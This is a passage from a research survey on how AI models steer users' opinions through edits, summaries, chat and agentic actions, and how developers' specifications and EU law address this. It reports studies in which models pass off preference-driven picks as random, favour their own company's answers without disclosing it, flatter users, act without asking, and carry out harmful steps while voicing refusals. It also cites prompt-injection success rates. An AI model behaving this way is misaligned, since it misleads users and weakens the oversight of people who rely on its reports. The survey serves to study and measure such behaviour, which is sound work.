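In the example, this is 0.02 × 0.8 ÷ 0.28. The formula assumes that everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn, and exerts as much total influence as they receive.

A network doesn't always amplify the shift. If stubbornness is 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the final shift is 0.0125, less than the shift in one message. When m is 0.9, the network amplifies the shift only if stubbornness is below about 0.47.

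The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom had Gemma edit their posts about abortion. The average opinion shifted up to 8.9 times as much as the edits alone would have shifted it. This ratio can be high even when the final shift is modest, if the shift from the edits alone is tiny.

The formula and the simulation show what follows from their assumptions but are not evidence about how people behave. Both assume that people keep averaging their friends' opinions and take edited posts at face value. The second assumption has some support, since readers in the British experiment on AI writing assistance attributed more extreme opinions to people whose texts a model had written or edited. A lasting shift would also require people to keep using models that lean the same way. LinkedIn's button for improving posts, one of the researchers' main examples,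 no longer exists.

### Stances lost between writer and reader

When one person uses AI to write a message and another uses it to read the message, the writer's position can change at each step. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested both steps together in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. The same model then read the argument, without seeing the original instructions, and picked the stance it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions. Their "stance preservation rate" is the share of cases in which the model picked the original stance. Random guessing would give 0.2.

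GPT-4.1 scored highest of the nine models, at 0.686. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.593, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest, at 0.438.

Most of GPT-5.4's errors concerned the strength of an opinion. It preserved "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but plain "agree" only 14.7% of the time, usually changing it to "agree strongly". It preserved whether a message was in favour, against or neutral about 92% of the time. A short argument for one side has little room for doubts, so it easily sounds more committed than its author. Mild disagreement grew stronger about as often as mild agreement did, so both sides look more extreme but neither is favoured.

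Some stances did reverse. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". By majority vote, all 20 arguments that should have expressed mild agreement expressed disagreement, so GPT-5.4 made that error when writing them. It also misread the arguments for mild disagreement, classifying them as strong when the human readers found them mild. Individual people agreed with the human majority 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because each of them helped form the majority, and it covers only one proposition.

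Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and giving it more time to reason raised its preservation rate to 0.775. But the extra reasoning lowered its success rate at preserving neutrality to 0.607, from 0.721 with checking alone.

Whether models polarise or moderate opinions depends on the task. Models made opinions stronger when they argued for an assigned stance, but people who had a chatbot write much of their essay more often ended up with an essay that took no side. In Alessa and colleagues' study of summaries, most of the models mainly turned positive and negative product reviews into neutral ones.

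### One instruction in a system prompt

Two products can use the same model and still lean differently, because each company adds its own system prompt. Users rarely see these instructions, but X has published those for its "Explain this post" button, which uses the model Grok to add three points of context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the published instructions to recreate the feature. They had Grok explain 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, five times each, and then had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

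When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of Grok's claims backed the post's position and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points.

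X's prompt contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed them one at a time and found that only one made a significant difference to the lean. That guideline was for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who approves). Including it widened the gap by 20 points, and without it the researchers could no longer detect a lean in either direction.

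The 24-point gap may partly reflect differences between the two sets of posts, such as one set containing more claims that Grok could confirm. But such differences can't explain the effect of the guideline, because the researchers tested the same posts with and without it. The guideline sets a general tone for explaining posts, so someone checking system prompts for political instructions could easily overlook it. It might produce a different lean on another issue, but the researchers did not test this.

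### The API and the consumer app

Like most research on models, the recreation of X's feature used the API, the programming interface for developers. Results from the API may not apply to the apps most people use, because companies can add instructions, safety filters and memory to an app, or send some questions to a different model.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to compare the two access routes. They measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Unlike a lean, sycophancy favours whatever the user already thinks, so a sycophantic model would reassure the board member whether she supported standardised tests or opposed them.

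The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 1,000 of the posts, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. GPT-4o rated whether each answer to these posts affirmed the poster's feelings or behaviour, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's account. Another test used 1,000 conflicts, each told from both sides in separate conversations. A model counted as sycophantic if it told both parties that they were not at fault. The table averages the four measures.

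| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the app | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% | +18.0 |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% | +18.4 |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% | −7.8 |

All four models softened their criticism more often in the app than through the API, but the other measures varied by model. ChatGPT accepted the user's account about 30 percentage points more often in the app, while Gemini did so slightly less often. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in only 43.0% in the app, the largest difference in the study.

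The results are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers submitted every prompt to the apps three times, and for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and measure, all three rounds led to the same conclusion. They also set the API's randomness to its minimum for the three models that allowed it, and none of the conclusions changed.

The researchers could not identify why the apps were more sycophantic than the APIs. They suspect that the apps are instructed to sound warm and supportive. For DeepSeek, they suggest that China's emphasis on social harmony may have contributed, but the same Chinese company provides both the API and the app, so culture alone can't explain the difference. Some of the behaviour they measured may be appropriate, since a kind answer to an upset person often affirms their feelings. This objection applies less to the test with both sides of a conflict, because clearing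 both parties of blame requires inconsistent judgements.

An earlier study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. A model played users who were drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants pasted in its messages by hand. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app.

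The GPT-4o result is the opposite of what Klem and Peters found for a later ChatGPT model. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Klem and Peters used single questions about everyday conflicts, while Kirgis and colleagues used long conversations with a user in distress, and a safety measure in the app might affect only those conversations. The GPT-5 difference could also be noise, because Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route, and their two human graders agreed only moderately. Still, both studies show that API tests can give an inaccurate picture of how a model behaves in the app, even though OpenAI presented the API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

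A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In August 2025, another project's test of GPT-5 through the API found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October with the same opening prompts, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor. Small differences in procedure probably don't explain the reversal, since GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests.

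Neither comparison of access routes measured the model's leanings on political issues or products. A company's extra instructions could change those too, as X's prompt did, but the size of the difference between the API and the app is unknown.

### Stated preferences, advice and effort

Testers often ask models directly what they value or prefer. Whether the answers predict behaviour depends on the kind of behaviour.

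Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five leading models rank 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The rankings implied by this advice were nearly identical to the models' own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low. The user's request acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own preferences.

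The same preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. On complex agentic tasks, the researchers found no effect of preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, got a similar result for writing. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. In 51.2% of comparisons, a rate indistinguishable from chance, judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for an outcome the model had ranked high. Simply urging the models to do well produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect differences in quality.

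These tests measure effort, but an agent can work equally hard for everyone and still make biased choices. A closer test of agentic steering would give an agent money to donate and check whether its donations follow its stated preferences as closely as its advice does.

### Choices that reflect a model's preferences

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested a simple delegated choice. A group of friends in Los Angeles could not agree on a weekend activity and asked a model to pick one of two at random. The researchers had separately asked the model to rate 100 such activities. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated strongly with how often it picked each activity (r = 0.82), although the friends had told it to ignore preferences.

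The bias persisted when the model could use a clock as a source of random numbers (r = 0.53). It often looked at the time first and then decided what the digits would mean. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 was choosing between climbing a mountain (which it had rated 73 out of 100) and going to a nightclub (20.5). After one clock reading, it picked the mountain. After another, the same rule would have picked the nightclub, but it used a different rule. A coin-flipping tool left much less room for this and reduced GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14. Models mostly presented their picks as random. The researchers could not rule out that the models were choosing what they considered best for the friends, but the friends had not asked for that.

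The researchers also had coding agents pick the best of four answers to each question in a series. The same model had written all four, but random labels attributed them to different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent Claude Code chose the answer labelled as coming from Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, 37% of the time and the one labelled as coming from OpenAI's GPT-4o 26%. OpenAI's agent Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced its choices. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers.

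GPT-5.4, the model behind Codex in this test, had shown no preference for OpenAI when it made forecasts about AI or helped with a career decision. Testing it only in conversation would therefore have missed the bias. But the bias appeared in only one of the two sets of questions, so it may have a cause other than loyalty to OpenAI.

Claude models favoured their own company in conversation. In one test, a user considering a better-paid but duller job asked for research on whether interesting work matters. When the new job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how people can make their jobs more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model mentioned a possible conflict of interest in just over half of its answers about offers from Anthropic. A reader who checked the citation would find a real paper, but could not tell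 from one answer that the model's decision to cite it depended on the employer.

Models already influence some real judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference in 2026. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. The AI reviews scored papers a full point higher on average. They also focused less on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce its results. The people who handed their reviews to AI may have been more lenient or less interested to begin with, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

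### Saying one thing and doing another

How much an agent can steer its user also depends on how often it asks before acting. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models first judged whether an agent in 48 scenarios should go ahead with a proposed action or ask the user. They then carried out the same tasks themselves. Every model chose to ask less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question, though it could ask at any time. The models most willing to act in their judgements were not the most willing in practice. The two tests differed in several ways, so tool use may not be the only reason for the gap.

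A model may object to an action while carrying it out. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models had taken a substantive step with their tools. In 8.6% of them, a model performed a harmful action and also refused or raised an ethical objection in its text. Two Llama models account for about half of these cases, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 took no substantive steps. An evaluator who read only the text could record a harmful action as a safe refusal.

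*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models in 4,941 scenarios and found that the dialogue they wrote often departed from the values they had stated, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

Some measurements make the gap between a model's stated values and its choices look larger than it is. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they endorsed 56 values in 132 combinations of country and topic, then had them choose between an action that fitted the value and one that didn't. GPT-4o mini scored 0.56 out of 1 for consistency, yet its choice contradicted its stated value in only 15.5% of cases. The score is much lower than that rate suggests because it measures only how well the rejected values match, and gives no credit when a model endorses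 a value and then acts on it. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that most tests force models to choose between two options. A model with no real preference must still pick one, and that choice can seem to contradict its earlier answer.

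## Whether rules written for chat apply to the other interfaces

A specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec* and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and both companies use them in training. Both want models to leave people free to form their own opinions, but much of the detail assumes a conversation. In the *Model Spec* (2025), nearly every worked example is an exchange of messages in which the assistant can add a caveat, ask a question or mention the other side. When a model finishes the school board member's sentence, it may have room for only five words, which her colleague will read as hers.

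### Which models and products they cover

OpenAI's document covers the models behind its own products and those it offers to developers through the API, but some of its commitments are narrower. OpenAI promises users of its consumer products, such as ChatGPT, that they can learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages other developers to follow the same principle but does not require them to. The board member therefore has more protection in ChatGPT than in another company's email editor, even if both run the same model.

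These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, with a few other small changes. The notes mention no new rules for particular interfaces.

OpenAI allows its rules to differ between "surfaces", its word for the places where people use a model. It has also written rules for a single product, ChatGPT. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. But the Model Spec's main distinction relevant to interfaces is between interactive use, where a person talks with the model, and programmatic use, where software processes the output.

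For example, someone might ask a model only to add type annotations to a short program that should find the smallest number in a list but wrongly returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The model should add the annotations without fixing the bug. In a chat, it should also point out the bug, but if a developer has asked for nothing but the code, it should not mention it.

Inline completion fits neither category well. Software receives the output, so the use looks programmatic, but a person reads the text soon after. If the model treats the request as programmatic, it should supply the text without questions or comments. OpenAI acknowledges that a model in an API application can't know whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees.

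*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) covers Anthropic's general-access models, both in the company's own products and through its API. It states that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" the document.

### What they ask of a model

OpenAI forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. Experiments also measure steering that results from an unintended lean. If a model unintentionally suggests more arguments for testing than against it, OpenAI's rule applies only if an accidental lean counts as an agenda, and the text does not make clear whether it does.

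A stricter rule, which neither users nor developers can override, forbids models from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. A model may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to change their political views.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign.

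On contested topics, OpenAI wants models to present the strongest arguments for each significant position, giving each one attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. Users and developers can override this default. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where other companies' customisations must not introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits OpenAI not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer political opinions.

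Both documents cover editing. OpenAI tells models to change only the parts of a text that the user asked them to change. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an essay to flow better and probably doesn't want its content changed. They also ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and the right of companies that build products on Claude to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them.

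For agents, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy", a shared understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one of its examples, a user wants a business trip to London, and the agent confirms the dates, the area for the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before booking anything. An agent must keep to the agreed scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

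### The norms applied to the school board

In the example of the faulty program, a model in a chat can talk to the user outside the code. Many of the norms depend on this. In inline completion, the model can only suggest text for the writer's own document.

The norm of giving several sides is hard to follow when the tool is completing a sentence. If the board member types "In my view, standardised tests", the tool can continue with "are a fair way to" or "put too much pressure on", and either continuation takes a side. The tool could offer each one half the time, so that its suggestions balance over many users. But if each suggestion moved the writer's view 2 points toward the side it took, every writer would be affected while the average effect was zero. S compares averages, so it would not detect these shifts.

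The tool could instead follow the side the writer has already taken. OpenAI lets models argue for one side on request, and a half-finished argument could be considered such a request. The tool would then be less likely to change her position, but it could make her sound more certain than she is. This approach is also no help when her sentence doesn't yet show a position.

The remaining option is for a writing assistant to suggest nothing when a sentence would commit the writer to a view. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a controversial topic in a chat as a form of agenda, because refusal implicitly supports the status quo. But when a writing assistant offers no suggestion, the writer just chooses her own words. A rule against silence that protects users in a chat would therefore expose them to more steering if it were applied to inline suggestions.

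When the board member asks a chatbot about testing, it should give more attention to positions with better evidence, but when it summarises the 200 comments, it should give weight to what the parents wrote, even if it finds their evidence weak. A model that applied the chat rule to the summary would misrepresent the parents' views to the board. The agent can order only one test, but it can first show the board member a shortlist with the strongest reason for each option.

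OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Inline completion removes both hedged options, because a "perhaps" in the board member's email would express her doubt and not the model's. A model that would have hedged in a chat must either sound certain or suggest nothing. Without a suggestion, she only has to type a few more keystrokes, so a completion tool should suggest nothing much more readily than a chatbot should decline to answer.

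Uncertainty in a summary is more about the comments than the tests. The model can be sure about the comments and still know little about the parents who did not write. An agent can state its assumptions, but doing so is of little use unless it happens before the purchase.

The chat rule of asking when a request is unclear makes little sense for a completion tool, which would have to interrupt the user in the middle of a sentence. It could at most ask once, in its settings, whether the user wants suggestions that express opinions. A summariser could ask what the summary is for, if the product lets it reply with a question.

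The norm applies directly to agents, but OpenAI's version does little about an agent's lean toward particular options. An agent should seek confirmation for actions that go beyond what the request implies. For actions the request logically requires, it only needs to say what it will do. If the board member tells it to find a good reading test and order one, choosing a test is clearly required. The agent might still ask before paying, since a purchase can be hard to reverse. OpenAI wants the agent to explain in such confirmations what information it will send, to whom, and whether the recipient seems trustworthy, but OpenAI doesn't mention the options the agent rejected.

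The scope has the same limitation, because a budget of $4,000 allows every test below that price. It limits what the agent can spend but not which publisher it favours. OpenAI does say that a good scope should settle the most important uncertainties about the user's goals. An agent that followed this advice would ask what the user means by "good", which would leave less room for its own preferences. OpenAI also warns that constant requests could get users into the habit of confirming everything, as many developers already report doing.

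Developers have more control over disclosure than over any other norm. By default, a model should not withhold information that would materially change what the user believes, but a developer can explicitly override this rule. In OpenAI's example, a company has its chatbot deny knowing which model it runs on. OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead people may break its separate usage policies.

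By default, models should also keep the wording of their hidden instructions private. But in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a card quoting those instructions halved the chatbot's influence, while a label saying "AI" had no detectable effect. The disclosure that worked is therefore one a model should not make without permission. A company can give that permission or publish the instructions itself, as X did with its "Explain this post" button.

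The ban on manipulation covers every interface, but violations look different in each. In a chat, a single message can make a false claim or exploit a fear. A five-word completion rarely does either, and any bias may be visible only across thousands of suggestions. The test for a summary has to be whether its omissions favour a side, rather than whether it omits material, because every summary omits most of its material.

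An agent can also pass on somebody else's manipulation. OpenAI tells models to treat instructions on web pages as information with no authority. This protects the board member if a publisher's page contains a hidden instruction to buy its test. It does not obviously help against a "best seller" label, because the label is information and not an instruction.

| Norm | Inline completion | Chat | Summary | Agentic action |
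|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give several sides | No counterpart in one suggestion | Applies directly | Needs translation: represent the comments in proportion | Needs translation: show a shortlist before ordering |
| State uncertainty | No counterpart in the text, though the tool can stay silent | Applies directly | Needs translation: say how far the comments represent parents | Needs translation: state assumptions before acting |
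| Ask when unclear | No counterpart mid-sentence | Applies directly | Needs translation: ask about the purpose beforehand | Applies directly, but should include what "good" means |
| Disclose influence | Needs translation: the product must do it beside the text | Applies directly, unless the developer forbids it | Needs translation: say what is missing and link to the comments | Needs translation: report rejected options and paid placement |
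| Do not manipulate | Needs translation: judge many suggestions together | Applies directly | Needs translation: check whether omissions favour a side | Applies directly to what it tells her, needs translation for its choices |

Prohibitions generally apply to other interfaces better than duties to add something. A model limited to five words can still avoid pursuing its own goals, but it doesn't have room to give a balanced account.

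### The case that general principles carry over

Both companies intend their principles to apply beyond chat. OpenAI applies its most basic commitments, including those against manipulation and undermining human autonomy, to all deployments of its models. It also tells models to follow the intent behind instructions as well as their wording. Someone who knows why balance and honesty matter could work out the translations in the table without much difficulty, and a capable model might too.

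Askell and colleagues rely on this kind of reasoning. They mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules, and they explain the rules they do impose. Ideally, they want Claude to understand its situation well enough that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". They expect a mix of judgement and a few well-understood rules to generalise better than unexplained constraints.

One argument that rules written for chat carry over to other interfaces is that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader picture of itself. Suppose a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the user. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and behave accordingly in unrelated situations. Good lessons might spread in the same way, so a model that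 learned in conversation to respect people's opinions could also respect those opinions when finishing their sentences.

The same process could work in reverse. If a company trained a completion tool to maximise the number of accepted suggestions, the model might learn to favour agreement over accuracy and do the same in other tasks. The argument supports the view that training in one interface affects the others, but it doesn't show that the effects will be good.

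General principles also last longer than detailed rules because products change quickly. Products often combine interfaces, as the bookshop chatbot did, so a separate rule for each interface would leave gaps. Principles need not be vague. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but he also finds concrete tools for applying them, such as definitions, ranked priorities and worked examples.

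### The case that they do not

A model may understand a principle but have no way to act on it. A model that completes text at the cursor may have no room for a caveat, and one that writes summaries can't link to the originals if the product displays only plain text. In such cases, the company that designs the interface has to meet the principle, but the specification is addressed to the model.

A deeper problem is that in inline completion the model writes the user's words. OpenAI points out that a language model can continue any text, but that it fine-tunes its own models on conversations in which they play only the assistant. The honesty rules cover how the assistant expresses its own confidence and what it may assert. They give much less guidance on sentences that the board member will assert, and a model that made her email more balanced than her opinion would misrepresent her.

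Some products may use a model that the specification doesn't describe. Suggestions have to appear almost instantly, which favours small, fast models, and a company may train one just for that. A developer's main document doesn't necessarily apply to all of its models, and Anthropic makes an exception for specialised ones. Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested "decision models" as shoppers. These models choose from a list and produce no text, so they can't state uncertainty or ask a question, whatever their principles.

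Companies also add their own instructions to their products. Both specifications understandably give them considerable freedom to do so, because a recipe app and a law firm need different behaviour. But a single instruction to challenge mainstream narratives was enough to bias Grok's explanations of posts about abortion. A model could therefore follow its principles in every interface and still be biased in whatever direction a product's owner had told it to take.

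Even a rule written for the right interface may fail. Both specifications tell models not to alter a writer's meaning, and researchers repeated the instruction in their tests, but the models' edits still shifted opinions. The specifications are clear enough here, so the difficulty is getting models to comply. When carrying out tasks, models also asked users less often than their own judgements about the same tasks implied they should.

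Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more predictable than judgement and make violations easier to identify. They favour such rules where errors are severe or where a model's judgement may not be robust enough. Their criteria support firmer rules for interfaces whose influence users are unlikely to notice. A user may notice a one-sided answer in a chat and complain, but few users noticed the slant in autocomplete, and nobody can see from a summary alone what it leaves out. Testers must catch the errors that users miss, and they can check "do not complete a sentence at the point where it takes a side" far more easily than "respect the writer's autonomy".

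A company could accept this argument and still keep general principles for all its models, adding a short set of rules for completion, summaries and agents, as OpenAI did for teenagers in ChatGPT. The tools would be somewhat clumsier, since a model following a strict rule would sometimes withhold a suggestion that the writer wanted.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could measure what the two sides disagree about by training three copies of one model. The first would receive no training on steering. The second would learn the principles from conversations only, and the third would also practise them in completions, summaries and agentic tasks. All three would then complete the same unfinished sentences about testing.

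Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the first copy's opinionated completions favour testing, compared with 52% for the third copy. Training in every interface has then removed 18 points of the lean. If the second copy scores 54%, conversation alone has removed 16 of those 18 points, and the principles have carried over almost completely. If it scores 67%, only a sixth of the benefit has carried over:

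share carried over = (70 − 67) ÷ (70 − 52) = 3 ÷ 18

The comparison is informative only if the second copy also leans less in conversation. Otherwise it may never have learned the principle.

A variation would test Anthropic's claim that explaining rules helps models to generalise. One copy of the model would learn only the rules in conversation, and another would learn the rules and the reasons for them. If the claim is right, the second copy should do better in interfaces that neither has practised, even if both do equally well in chat.

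Existing tests are only indirect evidence, and they conflict. In Slama and colleagues' study, models' advice on donations closely matched the preferences they stated elsewhere, which shows that a disposition can carry over from one task to another. But both tasks were conversations. When Tsirtsis and colleagues compared models' stated opinions with the way they edited other people's posts, the match was only moderate. Neither study compared a model before and after training on a specification, so neither can show whether such training would reduce a lean in only one interface or in all of them.

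Tests of this kind would not include the product's own instructions. If principles carried over well in the bare model but a lean reappeared in finished products, the fix would have to come from the companies that write system prompts, and better training examples would not help much.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies regardless of their own principles. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company therefore can't escape the ban merely by showing that it did not intend the distortion. But it is hard to call an accidental lean in autocomplete a purposeful technique, or a small shift in one board member's opinion significant harm.

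Article 50, on transparency, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty suits chat, where almost everyone already knows. The article does not require providers to disclose which side a chatbot's answers favour.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems are exempt if they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The exception seems intended for tasks like correcting grammar, but in one test described earlier, Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason for opposing self-driving cars when asked to do only that. Because the law joins the two conditions with "or", a provider could argue that such an edit is exempt as standard editing even though it changed the meaning. It is also uncertain how far the exception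 covers inline completion, since suggesting the next words goes beyond correcting existing ones.

Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest has a separate duty to disclose that an AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A European school board that published an AI summary of parents' comments would have to disclose that an AI wrote it, unless it met this exception. The duty would not cover a summary that only the board members read. Article 50 also does not require an agent to tell its user which products it rejected.

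The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* presents research by Tsirtsis and colleagues on edited posts as evidence of a gap in the law. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, focus on systemic risks, harmful content and threats to democratic processes. Neither directly addresses many small edits that each shift a post slightly in the same direction. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, describes this as a form of influence "the law has yet to catch up with". Each edit may be harmless and even welcome to the writer, so a rule against harmful individual outputs would prohibit few of them.

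## How to evaluate steering in each interface

Developers and researchers already run large tests for political bias and manipulation. Most of these tests grade a model's written answer to a single message, so they cover chat far better than the other interfaces.

### What current tests cover

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 American political and cultural topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to equally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades ChatGPT's answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a good reason. The worst-case scores of two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced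 bias by about 30%.

The overall score measures how biased an answer is, not which side it favours. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would score badly even though it favoured neither. The test also excludes web search, so it doesn't cover answers in which ChatGPT summarises pages it has found. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, almost a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

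Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model treats opposing political sides alike. Each of its 1,350 pairs of prompts asks for help with the same topic from opposite sides, and a Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, though Anthropic tested GPT-5 without a system prompt and the other two with one. The requests include essays and stories, so the test covers some drafting as well as chat. But a model that helps both sides equally on request could still favour one when the user doesn't mention a side.

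*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests which stances models take in drafts they write from scratch. It combines 3,916 templates from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues in neutral, positive and negative wording, for about 2.5 million prompts. With neutral wording, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the issues, and on 111 of those the stance was for or against. Some of these stances are welcome, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. The more consistently the model favoured an issue by default, the harder it was to make the model argue purely against that issue. IssueBench doesn't cover inline completion or edits to a user's own text.

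*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing steering in rewriting and summaries. It used 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour in 14 models. One of these, "sneaking", means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Sneaking occurred in 79% of the relevant conversations, but the rate in everyday use is probably lower because the prompts were designed to provoke it. The graders recorded whether the meaning had changed but not in which direction, so the result doesn't show whether the models lean towards particular views. Another category, brand bias, covers chatbots that praise their own developer's products, but not agents that buy them.

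Developers also publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It repeats the paired test with and without the system prompt of Anthropic's app. Without the system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The rest of the card's bias section covers social stereotypes and election misuse, and does not test inline suggestions, summaries or purchases.

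In a separate test, a version of the model with reduced safety training ran influence campaigns on simulated social media. It scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other. The test measures how useful the model could be to a propagandist, not how it steers its own users. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on the same subject in the November card for Mythos 5.2.

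Anthropic tests security separately for each interface. Its September card reports how often hidden instructions hijack the model when it writes code, operates a computer or uses a browser. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts during coding and 0.07% during computer use. The attacks and scenarios differed between the two, but a single average would have hidden the gap. Nobody appears to publish similar results by interface for steering.

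All of these bias tests use models as graders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But graders that agree could be making the same mistakes, since Röttger and colleagues found that models from different companies took strikingly similar stances. Graders can also differ in what they accept. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

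### Measures for writing tools

To test inline completion, researchers can give a tool many unfinished sentences and record which side each suggestion takes. A suggestion reaches the text only if the writer accepts it, so the measure should take acceptance into account:

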